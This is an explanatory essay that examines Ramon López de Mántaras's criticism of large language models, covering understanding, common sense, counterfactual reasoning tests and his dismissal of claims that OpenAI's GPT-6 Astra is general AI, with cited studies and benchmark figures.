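# Ramon López de Mántaras on ChatGPT, large language models and generative AI

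## Who López de Mántaras is and the ideas he brought to ChatGPT

Ramon López de Mántaras (born 1952) is a Spanish computer scientist and physicist. He is one of Spain's best-known critics of the claims companies and the press make about ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, and its successors. These systems are a form of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video from patterns in data. They run on large language models, neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. López de Mántaras holds that language models produce plausible text without understanding it, that they recite more than they reason, and that they do not lead to general intelligence. He thinks the danger comes from deception, misplaced trust and corporate power, and he is dismissive of fears of a future superintelligence.

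He has worked in AI since 1975, when few people in Spain did. According to CiTIUS, a research centre in Santiago de Compostela whose scientific committee he chairs, he has doctorates in physics from Toulouse and in computer science from Barcelona, and a master's degree from Berkeley. He then founded and directed the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute of Spain's national research council (IIIA-CSIC), where he is now an emeritus professor. He has published more than 300 scientific papers and won Spain's national research prize for mathematics and information technology in 2018. He now researches reasoning by analogy, how machines might learn cause and effect, and how learning in one task might carry over to another.

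He has set out his criticism mostly in Spanish and Catalan, for general readers. The main texts, in order, are these:

- July 2020: *El traje nuevo de la inteligencia artificial* ("Artificial intelligence's new clothes"), in the magazine *Investigación y Ciencia*.
- 2022: *Intel·ligència artificial*, in the Catalan journal *Revista de Tecnologia*.
- After March 2023: an interview with the terminology journal Terminàlia.
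- September 2023 in Catalan, September 2024 in Spanish: the book *100 cosas que hay que saber sobre inteligencia artificial* ("100 things to know about artificial intelligence").
- 2023/24: *¿Qué es la inteligencia artificial?*, an article with the computer scientist Pere Brunet.
- July 2024: slides for the talk *¿Es realmente inteligente la Inteligencia Artificial?* ("Is artificial intelligence really intelligent?").
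- January 2026: a lecture in Catalan under the same title, *¿És realment intel·ligent la Intel·ligència Artificial?*, for the Catalan Physics Society.
- 2026: an interview with *ComputerWorld*, here second-hand from Forgenex's *Ramón López de Mántaras*, an adaptation on an IT firm's blog.
- September 2026: *Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"*, a statement on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra.

### Two traditions of AI

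López de Mántaras and Brunet divide the field into knowledge-based and data-based AI. Knowledge-based AI works from the top down. People analyse which concepts and rules an expert uses in a domain and write them into a program in a language built on mathematical logic, and the program derives its answers from them. López de Mántaras's book describes an early program in this spirit, the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought to the 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College where the field took its name. It proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Newell and Simon later hypothesised that any system that can process symbols, whether it consists of circuits or nerve cells, has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. López de Mántaras neither accepts nor rejects this hypothesis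 in advance, and he sees AI as the science that tests it.

Data-based AI works from the bottom up. A learning algorithm extracts statistical patterns from a great many examples, without anyone writing down the rules. This approach needs data on a scale that did not exist until this century. López de Mántaras and Brunet cite an estimate by Franz Josef Och, a pioneer of machine translation, that translating well between two languages requires more than 150 million words of bilingual text and over a billion words in each language separately.

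They think knowledge-based AI is better at reasoning and planning, while data-based AI is better at tasks that mostly require detecting patterns, in which they include language. They expect hybrids of the two, known as neurosymbolic AI. According to Forgenex, López de Mántaras was still recommending neurosymbolic AI in 2026 as the alternative to generative AI.

### How a language model produces text

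A language model is data-based AI. Its neural network consists of layers of small computing units called artificial neurons. Every connection between them has a weight, or parameter, a number that represents how much that connection matters in the calculation, as Clarisó explains in *Inteligencia artificial generativa y sostenibilidad*. Since the network handles only numbers, words must first become vectors, which are lists of numbers. Words that often occur together in texts get vectors that lie close to each other. López de Mántaras gives the example of the Spanish word *banco*, which means both "bench" and "bank". Its vector lies near that of "seat" in one dimension and near that of "savings bank" in another, although "seat" and "savings bank" are far apart.

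Training starts from random weights. The network receives the opening of a text, say "to move the toy train, the child pulled the", and assigns a probability to every word that might follow. An algorithm compares this with the word that does follow in the text, perhaps "string", and works back from the last layer to the first, shifting each weight a little so that "string" would have come out as more probable. The procedure runs over an enormous body of text. In mathematical terms, the model splits the probability of a whole text into a chain of predictions,

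p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of a word given all the words before it, and training raises this product for the texts in the collection. (In practice the units are often fragments of words.) When someone uses the finished model, the weights normally stay fixed. The user's question goes in, the program picks one of the more probable next words, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete.

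López de Mántaras told Terminàlia that a language model calculates the probability that some words follow others. He added that a *large* language model differs in having trained on images and speech as well as text. But "large" usually refers to the size of the network and its training data, and many large models have handled text alone.

He also left out the later stages of training, which matter more for his argument. Developers then train the model on examples of well-followed instructions, on people's ratings of its answers and, more recently, on problems whose solutions a program can check. The model still produces one piece of text at a time, but its probabilities no longer reflect only which words tend to follow which in the original texts, because the later training also makes rewarded answers more likely. His description therefore fits a model after the first stage of training better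 than it fits a finished product.

### Narrow, general and strong AI

In his book, López de Mántaras calls an AI "specific" (usually "narrow" in English) if it behaves intelligently in only one specialised area. A grandmaster-level chess program cannot play draughts, a much simpler game, unless engineers redesign and retrain it, whereas any human chess player can learn draughts in a few minutes. General AI can carry out a wide range of very different tasks. Strong AI is the philosopher John Searle's term for a machine that is a mind rather than a simulation of one.

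López de Mántaras distinguishes general AI from strong AI, which many people treat as the same thing. He writes that strong AI, a machine that is a mind, would necessarily be general, but that a machine could be general without being a mind. The first claim assumes a mind something like ours, since a bat presumably has a mind but a fairly narrow set of skills. The second claim is sound, and it matters for ChatGPT. Proving that a language model understands nothing would not show that it falls short of general AI, nor would performing a thousand different tasks show that it understands anything. He does not always keep to this distinction himself. In his statement on GPT-6 Astra, he equates general AI with a thinking mind.

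López de Mántaras does not call general AI impossible. In 2020 he wrote that he could not imagine what advances it would take, or say whether anyone would ever achieve it, but that researchers should not give up on a question as large as the origin of life. He has been less cautious about intentionality. He and Brunet write that AI systems lack it and never will have it, but they cite an earlier text of his instead of arguing the point.

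### Common sense

López de Mántaras thinks AI remains narrow mainly because it lacks common-sense knowledge. His 2024 slides describe this as knowledge of obvious things that people gain by living and use to reach reasonable conclusions. It is practical and quick to use, though it still takes some reasoning. He contrasts it with expert knowledge, such as how nuclear fusion works.

He illustrates common sense with everyday examples. If someone says that they pricked an apple with a needle and that, when they pulled it out, "it" had a hole, the grammar doesn't settle which of the two has the hole, but every listener knows it is the apple. If we are told that a photograph of an adult carrying a much smaller person shows a father and son, we know which is which. We also know that to move an object on the end of a rope, we pull the rope rather than push it. We understand these cases because we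 already know what needles do to apples, how people grow and how ropes behave. He reckons there are millions of such facts. Writing them all into a program by hand would be hopeless, and people seldom write down what everybody knows, so common sense is difficult for both traditions of AI.

Common sense is also hard to measure. In the Spanish edition of the book, López de Mántaras reports a 2023 review in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis found serious gaps in the tests that researchers use for machine common sense. López de Mántaras concludes that there is no reliable way to tell how far AI systems have acquired it. This is a fair reply to companies that announce success, but without a reliable test, his own flat statement that machines have no common sense is equally hard to establish.

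### The criticism before ChatGPT

López de Mántaras had formed almost all of these ideas before ChatGPT existed. The title of his 2020 article alludes to Andersen's tale of the emperor's new clothes. In this comparison, deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is the new suit, and AI is still naked. He examines what each of the successes that had caused the excitement amounted to.

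López de Mántaras's first example is a 2015 report in *The Guardian* that computers had overtaken humans at recognising images. He checked the study and found that the machine could name five categories per image and was marked correct if any one of them was right. When only its first answer counted, its error rate was 18 per cent, against 5 per cent for humans, a figure based on one person. He also recalls a network that labelled a school bus an ostrich after researchers had changed the picture in ways humans could not see.

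He complains that game-playing programs carry nothing over from one game to the next. The program AlphaZero reached superhuman level at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, but it needed a separate network for each game, trained from scratch. By contrast, in research published in 2015, his own group trained a robot to balance a double pendulum and passed what that robot had learned to a second one, which then learned to walk in considerably less time than it would have otherwise.

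His example for language is a short story. Juan, out of cash on a Friday night, takes his card to the only cash machine in the village, which swallows it. He meets a friend, they go for a beer, and he comes home rather merry. Any reader can work out that it was a bank card, that the friend probably paid, and that Juan will not get the card back before Monday. López de Mántaras wrote in 2020 that no language system of the time could make such inferences. Current language models routinely answer questions of this sort.

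He attributed these failures to the fact that deep learning finds correlations, not causes. A system can learn that cockcrow and sunrise go together, but not which causes the other. He thought that machines have what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called "competence without comprehension", and that they will probably need a body to comprehend. He also agreed with Searle, whose "Chinese room" thought experiment describes a man who answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding any of them. López de Mántaras wrote that Google Translate understands the texts it translates no better than this man understands the messages.

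In the 2022 article, López de Mántaras repeats the rope and cockcrow examples and adds that a vision system can detect a person in front of a wall without any knowledge that people cannot walk through walls. He also raises "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network trained to play Go and then trained to tell cats from dogs can no longer play Go. This is a good objection to networks that learn one task after another, but it has less force against a language model, which learns translation, summary and programming together from one mixed body of text. His explanation of why the public overrates AI holds up better. When we hear that a machine has mastered something very difficult, we assume it can do much else too, because a person who had mastered it could.

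He carried some of these ideas into the ChatGPT years unchanged. His article with Brunet repeats, almost word for word, the 2020 verdict that language processing remains very far from the human level. He has been consistent, but part of what he published after ChatGPT is a judgement on older machines.

### What he added after November 2022

In an interview with Terminàlia, he restated the Chinese room argument in linguistic terms. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure divided the linguistic sign into a signifier, the word as sound or writing, and a signified, its meaning. López de Mántaras said language models cannot learn meaning because they train only on signifiers, and he largely agreed with the linguist Emily Bender, who calls them "stochastic parrots". But he also said language technology was still very far from its limit, and suggested that language models inside robots might begin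 to connect words with things.

By July 2024 López de Mántaras could cite a test as well as a philosophical argument. In his slides he asks whether ChatGPT recites or reasons, and answers with counterfactual tasks, which are familiar problems with one rule changed so that a memorised solution no longer works. His view of where the technology was heading had also hardened. In 2020 he had blamed the field's slow progress towards general AI on its whole approach, not on a shortage of computing power. Now he wrote that generative AI is not the way to general AI but "todo lo contrario" (quite the opposite).

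His worries about society changed more than his theory did. In 2020 he was concerned about facial recognition, programs that estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, and autonomous weapons. ChatGPT added concerns about false statements in fluent prose, machines that imitate people, and students who let it do their writing and some of their thinking. The abstract of his January 2026 lecture, *¿És realment intel·ligent la Intel·ligència Artificial?*, still includes Dennett's phrase and the need for a body, and adds the criticism that the people who build these systems have worked on rhetoric instead of the understanding of language.

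## Whether language models understand and reason

The claim that ChatGPT understands nothing is at the centre of López de Mántaras's criticism. He never sets the argument out in numbered steps, but it has four:

1. Understanding language takes common sense and a model of how the world works.
2. People acquire both by living in the world and acting on it with a body.
3. A language model has no body and learns only from the form of language, the words without the things they refer to.
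4. So a language model can be very good at producing text and still understand none of it.

The conclusion is that language models have what Dennett called "competence without comprehension". In 2020 López de Mántaras suggested using the phrase to define present-day AI as the branch of computing that gives machines abilities without the capacity to understand. The conclusion follows from the three premises, but each of them is open to dispute.

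### Learning meaning from text alone

In his interview with Terminàlia, López de Mántaras draws on Saussure for the claim about form. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller apply the claim to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as whatever we can observe of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language that the speaker wants to convey. They conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation, because its training data contains only one side of it.

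They illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. Then it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with only some sticks to hand. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it has no useful reply.

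Current language models give sensible advice about bears, partly because people have written so much on the subject. This makes the octopus story less persuasive, because the story relied on the octopus failing to give such advice. It doesn't refute the argument, which is about what the octopus knows rather than what it can say.

Experiments on what networks learn internally are a more serious problem for the argument. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. The researchers could still read from the activity of its artificial neurons which side held which square. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Othello is a tiny, closed world, so we can't infer from this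 how much a network can learn about the real world from text. Bender and Koller could also answer that a board position is not a speaker's intention. López de Mántaras can't use that answer so easily, because he thinks language models lack a model of the world.

GPT-4 also showed some spatial ability, but it was brittle. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) described 100 rooms to it, each with three objects on different sides, and asked for the objects' coordinates. With the usual compass directions, it placed all three objects correctly in 98 rooms. When the researchers rotated the directions by 180 degrees, it did so in only 9, fewer than the roughly 17 expected from guessing, although it could repeat the new directions without a mistake.

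The premise about form also no longer fits many models. Many now train on images and speech too, as López de Mántaras told Terminàlia, and a picture of a rope provides information beyond language. Training on problems whose solutions a program can check adds another signal from outside the text. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning if its training paired language with something beyond language. Their argument therefore applies to text-only models and has much less force against current ones.

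### Whether understanding needs a body

López de Mántaras makes his strongest claim about the body in the 2020 article, where he writes that without one, neither the symbols of a knowledge-based program nor the internal state of a neural network can mean anything to the machine. He credits the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that living things are intelligent because they are in surroundings they can act on. In a small demonstration of this in 2015, researchers at his institute had iCub, a humanoid robot, play on a virtual keyboard until it learned which finger positions produced which notes. It could then reproduce sequences of notes. López de Mántaras is less definite in the 2024 slides, where he says that deep understanding requires a model of the world and asks whether a machine can learn one without a body.

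Acting on things is a good way to learn about them, but his argument requires it to be the only way. That is doubtful even for people, since those blind from birth know a good deal about colours from what others tell them.

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Because the model had learned mostly from text and images, this result is evidence that having a body is not the only way to learn how objects behave.

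The 39 failures are consistent with his view that a great deal is missing. A simulator is also tidier than a real kitchen, and he wrote in 2020 that nobody knew how to get a robot to learn to load a dishwasher in a real one. He had also suggested to Terminàlia that language models inside robots might begin to connect words with things, so he could count the result as partly in his favour. But the result fits badly with the idea that the knowledge has to come from the body.

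### The wall and the cock's crow

López de Mántaras and Brunet repeat his example of the vision system that knows nothing about people and walls. This is true of an image classifier, which only produces a label. A language model will say that people can't walk through walls and explain why. The example counts against a language model only if we have already decided that the model doesn't understand what it says.

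The cock's crow is a better example. It comes from Judea Pearl and Adnan Darwiche, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles. What a system can learn about the two events by observation alone is symmetrical:

P(crow) × P(sunrise | crow) = P(sunrise) × P(crow | sunrise).

Both sides give the probability of the two events together, and neither shows which event causes the other. To find out, someone has to intervene, for instance by keeping the cock quiet and seeing whether the sun rises anyway.

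This is right about passive observation, but a language model's training data include what people have written about their own interventions. The model can learn by reading that a silent cock doesn't delay the dawn, just as most of us learned by reading or hearing that smoking causes cancer. López de Mántaras could reply that the model is only repeating a causal fact that somebody else discovered.

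This reply does not apply to *CounterBench* (2025), whose questions concern invented causes and effects. Most models did little better than guess when researchers simply asked them the questions. With a method that led the models through the reasoning, GPT-4o answered every basic question correctly and DeepSeek-V3 got 99.6 per cent right. These models could work out what would have happened under rules they had never seen, but they needed a good deal of help.

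### What counts as understanding

Much of the disagreement over whether language models understand is about what "understanding" means. López de Mántaras told Terminàlia that language models do understand if understanding only means producing text that people find coherent, but he considers this definition superficial.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks language models understand in a fuller sense. He argues that predicting the next word really well requires understanding the words before it. As an example, he gave GPT-4 a puzzle in which the rooms of a house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years. GPT-4 advised painting the blue rooms and leaving the yellow ones alone. Good prediction may well require some internal account of the subject, but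 Hinton's argument doesn't show that this account resembles a person's.

Specialists were almost evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer (2023), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, cite a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers in which 51 per cent agreed that it could. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that there are several kinds of understanding, suited to different problems.

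López de Mántaras cites both Dennett and Searle in support of his view that machines understand "absolutely nothing", but only Searle's argument supports such an absolute claim. Dennett held that comprehension comes in degrees and grows out of many competences, and he spent decades arguing against Searle's Chinese room.

One experiment supported him at the time. UABDivulga's *Tu asistente virtual favorito te responde, ¿pero realmente te entiende?* (2025) describes a comparison of seven language models with 400 people. The linguist Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked both groups simple comprehension questions about short texts, and asked the models each question several times. Taken together, the models did no better than chance and often changed their answers. People were more accurate and made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-4 came much closer to people than the other models did. All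 seven models are now long out of date, so the study describes chatbots as they were around 2023.

López de Mántaras writes in his book that no reliable test of machine common sense exists, so testing cannot yet settle whether language models understand. Reasoning is easier to test because a reasoning problem can have a right answer.

### The chess test

In his July 2024 slides, López de Mántaras says that ChatGPT "recites", meaning that it retrieves something close to the question from its training data and paraphrases it. We can't tell from a high test score whether a model is reciting or reasoning, because it can do well from memory if its training data contained the test questions or close copies of them, a problem known as data contamination.

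The counterfactual tasks López de Mántaras discusses help distinguish general reasoning from memorisation. Wu and colleagues, who designed them, treat a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the particular question and w stands for the rules that apply. An ordinary test varies x, but they varied w and kept the kind of reasoning the same. A system that has learned the general procedure should do about as well under the new rules, while one that has memorised answers for the usual rules should do worse.

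López de Mántaras takes his example from their paper. GPT-4 had to determine whether a chess opening was legal, first in ordinary chess and then in a variant where each side's knights and bishops swap starting squares.

In his sample opening, White and Black move pawns to e4 and e6, then to d3 and d5. Next, White moves the piece on f1 to e2, and Black moves the piece on f8 to c5.

| Move | Ordinary chess | Knights and bishops swapped |
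|---|---|---|
| f1 to e2 | The piece is a bishop. It moves one square diagonally, to the square the pawn has left. Legal. | The piece is a knight. From f1 a knight can reach only d2, e3, g3 or h2. Illegal. |
| f8 to c5 | The piece is a bishop. It slides along the diagonal through e7 and d6, both empty. Legal. | The piece is a knight. From f8 a knight can reach only d7, e6, g6 or h7. Illegal. |

This opening is a poor example. A player who forgot about the swap would reject it too, since ordinary chess has no knight on f1. An opening that moves the knights to g3 and g6 would be a better example, because it is legal in the variant but not in ordinary chess. The full test is better balanced, with 200 openings that are legal only in the ordinary set-up and 200 only in the swapped one.

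When prompted to think step by step, GPT-4 judged 87.8 per cent of openings correctly in ordinary chess and 53.6 per cent in the variant. López de Mántaras rounds these to 90 and 54. With 400 yes-or-no questions, guessing scores within about five points of 50 per cent 19 times out of 20, so GPT-4's result in the variant was no better than guessing. It named the new starting squares of the knights and bishops correctly every time, so it hadn't missed the instruction, but it couldn't use the new set-up to judge openings.

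This is strong evidence that GPT-4's skill at judging openings depended on familiarity. López de Mántaras goes much further and presents it as support for the view that language models neither reason nor understand. Wu and colleagues didn't conclude that. They tested models on eleven kinds of task, and in most of them the models did worse under the changed rules but still better than chance.

In base nine, digits carry over at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 35 is 63. GPT-4 got 98.2 per cent of two-digit sums right in base ten and 38.6 per cent in base nine, where guessing would get almost none right. After 16 worked examples, it got 88.4 per cent of the base-nine sums right. A system that only recited could hardly improve so much from so few examples. Wu and colleagues think the same model can both reason and recite, which fits their figures better than the view that it does only one or the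 other.

He also overstates how new the changed tasks were. His slides describe them as very unlikely to have appeared in the training data, but Wu and colleagues claim only that they are less common. The swapped set-up is one of the starting positions of Chess960, an established variant. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) explains that Chess960 shuffles the back row so that players can't rely on memorised openings.

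Wu and colleagues did not test people, but supposed that people might also do worse under unfamiliar rules when short of time and would manage with enough of it. In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell compared people with GPT-4 on letter puzzles that used a scrambled alphabet. People coped well, but GPT-4 got much worse. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that GPT-4 solved such puzzles about as well as people once it could run code to count positions in the alphabet, so at least part of its trouble was with counting.

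### Newer models

The chess test used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, so we can't infer from the result how later models would do, especially those with much more training in working through problems before they answer.

The most similar later test also uses chess. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third were well-known positions that each appeared at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another third were reached by playing ten random legal moves for each side. For the rest, the researchers placed pieces on the board at random, which gave positions that would almost never arise in a game. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

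Every model played worse as the positions became less familiar. With little or no reasoning before answering, the models played the scattered positions at the level of random legal moves. Illegal moves also became much more common, though the rules were the same throughout. More reasoning helped, but each extra step brought a smaller relative gain in unfamiliar positions.

So López de Mántaras was right that familiarity matters a great deal, and it still mattered in models three years newer than his example. But Pleiss and colleagues ran Claude and Gemini only at their lowest reasoning settings, and the scattered positions may also be harder for reasons other than unfamiliarity. For example, the player to move can start in check, which makes most moves illegal.

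Small models show the pattern more starkly. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the score of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent, when the questions introduced rules that contradicted what the models had learned. Results from models of this size are a poor guide to how the best models perform.

### Problems nobody had solved

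An unsolved problem is a harder case for López de Mántaras than any rearranged chessboard, because the training data can't contain its solution. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

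Three days after the release, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two similar-looking quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are quick ways to calculate the determinant of larger tables, but the theorem rules out any comparable method for the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

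Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in his words, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Mathematicians recombine techniques they have read about, as the models arguably did, and when the combination settles a question that no one had been able to answer for 167 years, "reasoning" is the ordinary word for it. Plausible prose can't explain the result either, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. (López de Mántaras might call a language model that works with such a checker neurosymbolic.) "Reciting" was a fair description of how GPT-4 judged chess openings, but it is wrong as a general description of language models.

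These proofs don't affect Searle's argument, because a man following a rule book could in principle write out a proof without understanding it. But López de Mántaras has always used understanding to explain what machines can and can't do. In 2020 he argued that a translation program that really understood could answer questions about Juan and the cash machine, and that no system could do so. If such abilities are a sign of understanding, current models have some of it. Otherwise, he can still say that the models understand nothing, but he can no longer use this to predict where they will fail.

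## Whether language models lead to general intelligence

In his July 2024 slides, López de Mántaras gives one line to the thesis that generative AI leads away from general AI, so the reasons have to come from the rest of the talk. The main ones are that AI lacks common sense and a model of the world. If language models can have neither, making them bigger won't produce general AI. But that would only show that generative AI doesn't lead to general AI. To justify saying "quite the opposite", he needs a reason to think it makes general AI harder to reach.

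He comes closest to giving one in his 2026 interview, adapted in Forgenex's *Generative AI is an energy and cognitive dead end*. He complains that the big technology companies abandoned classical, knowledge-based AI although it had achieved extraordinary results at a much lower cost. On this view, generative AI does harm by crowding out better research. That is a reasonable worry about how the industry spends its money, but it supports his thesis only if classical AI was getting closer to general AI, and by his own account it was stuck on common sense too.

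In the interview he recommends combining generative AI with classical AI and applying them to specific problems instead of pursuing general AI. This is a change of emphasis from 2020, when he wrote that researchers should not give up on general AI, and from the 2024 slides, where he still called it the great scientific challenge.

### The price of generative AI

Forgenex quotes him as saying that generative AI requires "5 or 10% of the energy consumption of a large country", plus water. He doesn't name the country, and it isn't clear whether he means generative AI alone or everything that runs in data centres.

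The International Energy Agency's figures are for all data centres and for electricity only. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). That is equivalent to 11 or 12 per cent of annual electricity consumption in the United States (a little over 4,000 terawatt-hours), or about 5 per cent of China's (about 10,000 terawatt-hours).

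So his figure is about right if he means electricity and counts every data centre. It is too high for generative AI alone, since data centres also store files, stream films and process payments. It is also too high as a share of all energy, because electricity supplies only about a fifth of the energy the world consumes. But the trend supports his claim. The agency expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, and AI facilities to account for about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reports in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026).

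A comparison with the brain favours him even more. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles and games, paid people $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games. The foundation estimates in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a brain uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in that time. Astra's best run on its set of games cost almost $19,000. The gap is enormous, even though the $19,000 is a price rather than an energy bill and covers a different number of games.

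All this may be a good reason not to build general AI in this way, but it doesn't show that the attempt would fail, any more than the cost of the Apollo programme showed that rockets couldn't reach the Moon. Costs also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its general index at about 40 per cent of the cost per task. Astra did, however, cost about 60 per cent more per task than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

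### What OpenAI claimed for Astra

López de Mántaras applied his thesis to GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI released it in September 2026. In his statement for Science Media Centre Spain, he called the executives' talk of general AI "a major marketing strategy" to attract venture capital.

The talk of AGI (artificial general intelligence) came mostly from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He told reporters that people might one day date its arrival to about this model, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He also told reporters that AGI had come piece by piece, not in the single big moment he once predicted, as Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI's official documents on Astra cover abilities,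 safety measures and cybersecurity risks but don't formally declare AGI, as NDTV points out.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had himself recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while suggesting that it was "sort of" here or at least close. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he agreed with the description but thought the term mattered a good deal to a company that needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI, valued at more than $852 billion, was then preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to impress public investors as well as venture capitalists.

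There was also reason to be careful with the launch figures. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five numbers had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back.

López de Mántaras is probably right about the commercial motive. But companies also advertise things that are true, so we can't tell from the motive whether Astra is general AI, and he needs his other arguments for that.

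### Five definitions of general AI

López de Mántaras says in the statement that the concept of general AI is problematic because it has so many definitions. This dispute involves at least five, two of them his own.

| Who uses it | What general AI is | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | Which work counts as valuable |
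| OpenAI, elsewhere | AI systems that are generally smarter than humans | Smarter than which people, at what, and with which tools |
| ARC Prize | The ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can | How anyone could test every skill |
| López de Mántaras's book | AI that can carry out a wide range of very different tasks | How wide a range, and how well |
| López de Mántaras on Astra | A thinking mind comparable or superior to a human's | How to tell whether a machine has a mind |

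Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made the objections to OpenAI's two definitions in comments to Information Age. She said that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the charter's definition gives no weight to care or ethical judgement.

López de Mántaras concludes that with Astra "we are by no means dealing with" general AI. If nobody can agree what general AI is, denying that Astra qualifies is as hard as asserting it. He can be this definite because he relies on the most demanding definition, a thinking mind. He argues that Astra handles only the form of language and can't get from there to what the words mean, so it is even further from having a mind that thinks. He then treats such a mind and general AI as the same thing, linking the two with the phrase "that is to say".

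Those four words, at least in the English version, contradict the distinction López de Mántaras draws in his book between general and strong AI. By the book's definition, we would have to look at what Astra can do.

### The mixed benchmark results

The statement does discuss what Astra can do. López de Mántaras writes that showing a system meets OpenAI's broad definition takes more than exceptional benchmark scores and spectacular demonstrations. This is consistent with his book, where he criticises Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He thinks the game mostly tests the ability to deceive and covers only abilities that people can put into words. He wants a set of tests covering the full range of intelligence, including what robots need to see, touch and find their way around.

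He adds that Astra's results were mixed. Claude 5.1 was still ahead on some measures of software development, and Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on some other tests.

This was accurate when he wrote it. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra scored 67 at launch on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, against 70 for Claude Fable 5.1. On Artificial Analysis's general index, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra at 61.2, just above Sol's 60.9 and well below Fable 5.1's 65.7. But by 9 September, Artificial Analysis put Astra level with Fable 5.1 on both indices and six points ahead of Sol on the general one.

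Some of the declines remained. Artificial Analysis measured Astra at 68 per cent on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, and Sol at 72. Astra also scored about 45 points below Sol on GDPval-AA, which rates models by comparing their work on tasks from 44 occupations. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means Sol's work would win about 56 comparisons in 100. The decline is small but awkward for Brockman, because the benchmark comes from OpenAI's own collection of economically valuable tasks and is the closest of these tests to the definition in the company's charter.

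But the mixed results give López de Mántaras little support on general AI. A general system doesn't have to be the best at everything, or better than its predecessor at everything. And because Claude Fable 5.1 is also a language model, its lead over Astra can't count against the idea that language models lead to general AI.

### Tools, memory and neurosymbolic AI

He also argues that some of Astra's most spectacular results needed additional tools, memory and components that work differently from language models. He concludes that Astra is "a neurosymbolic AI rather than a pure LLM" (large language model) and "therefore" not general AI.

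The result that attracted the most attention was on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all of them.

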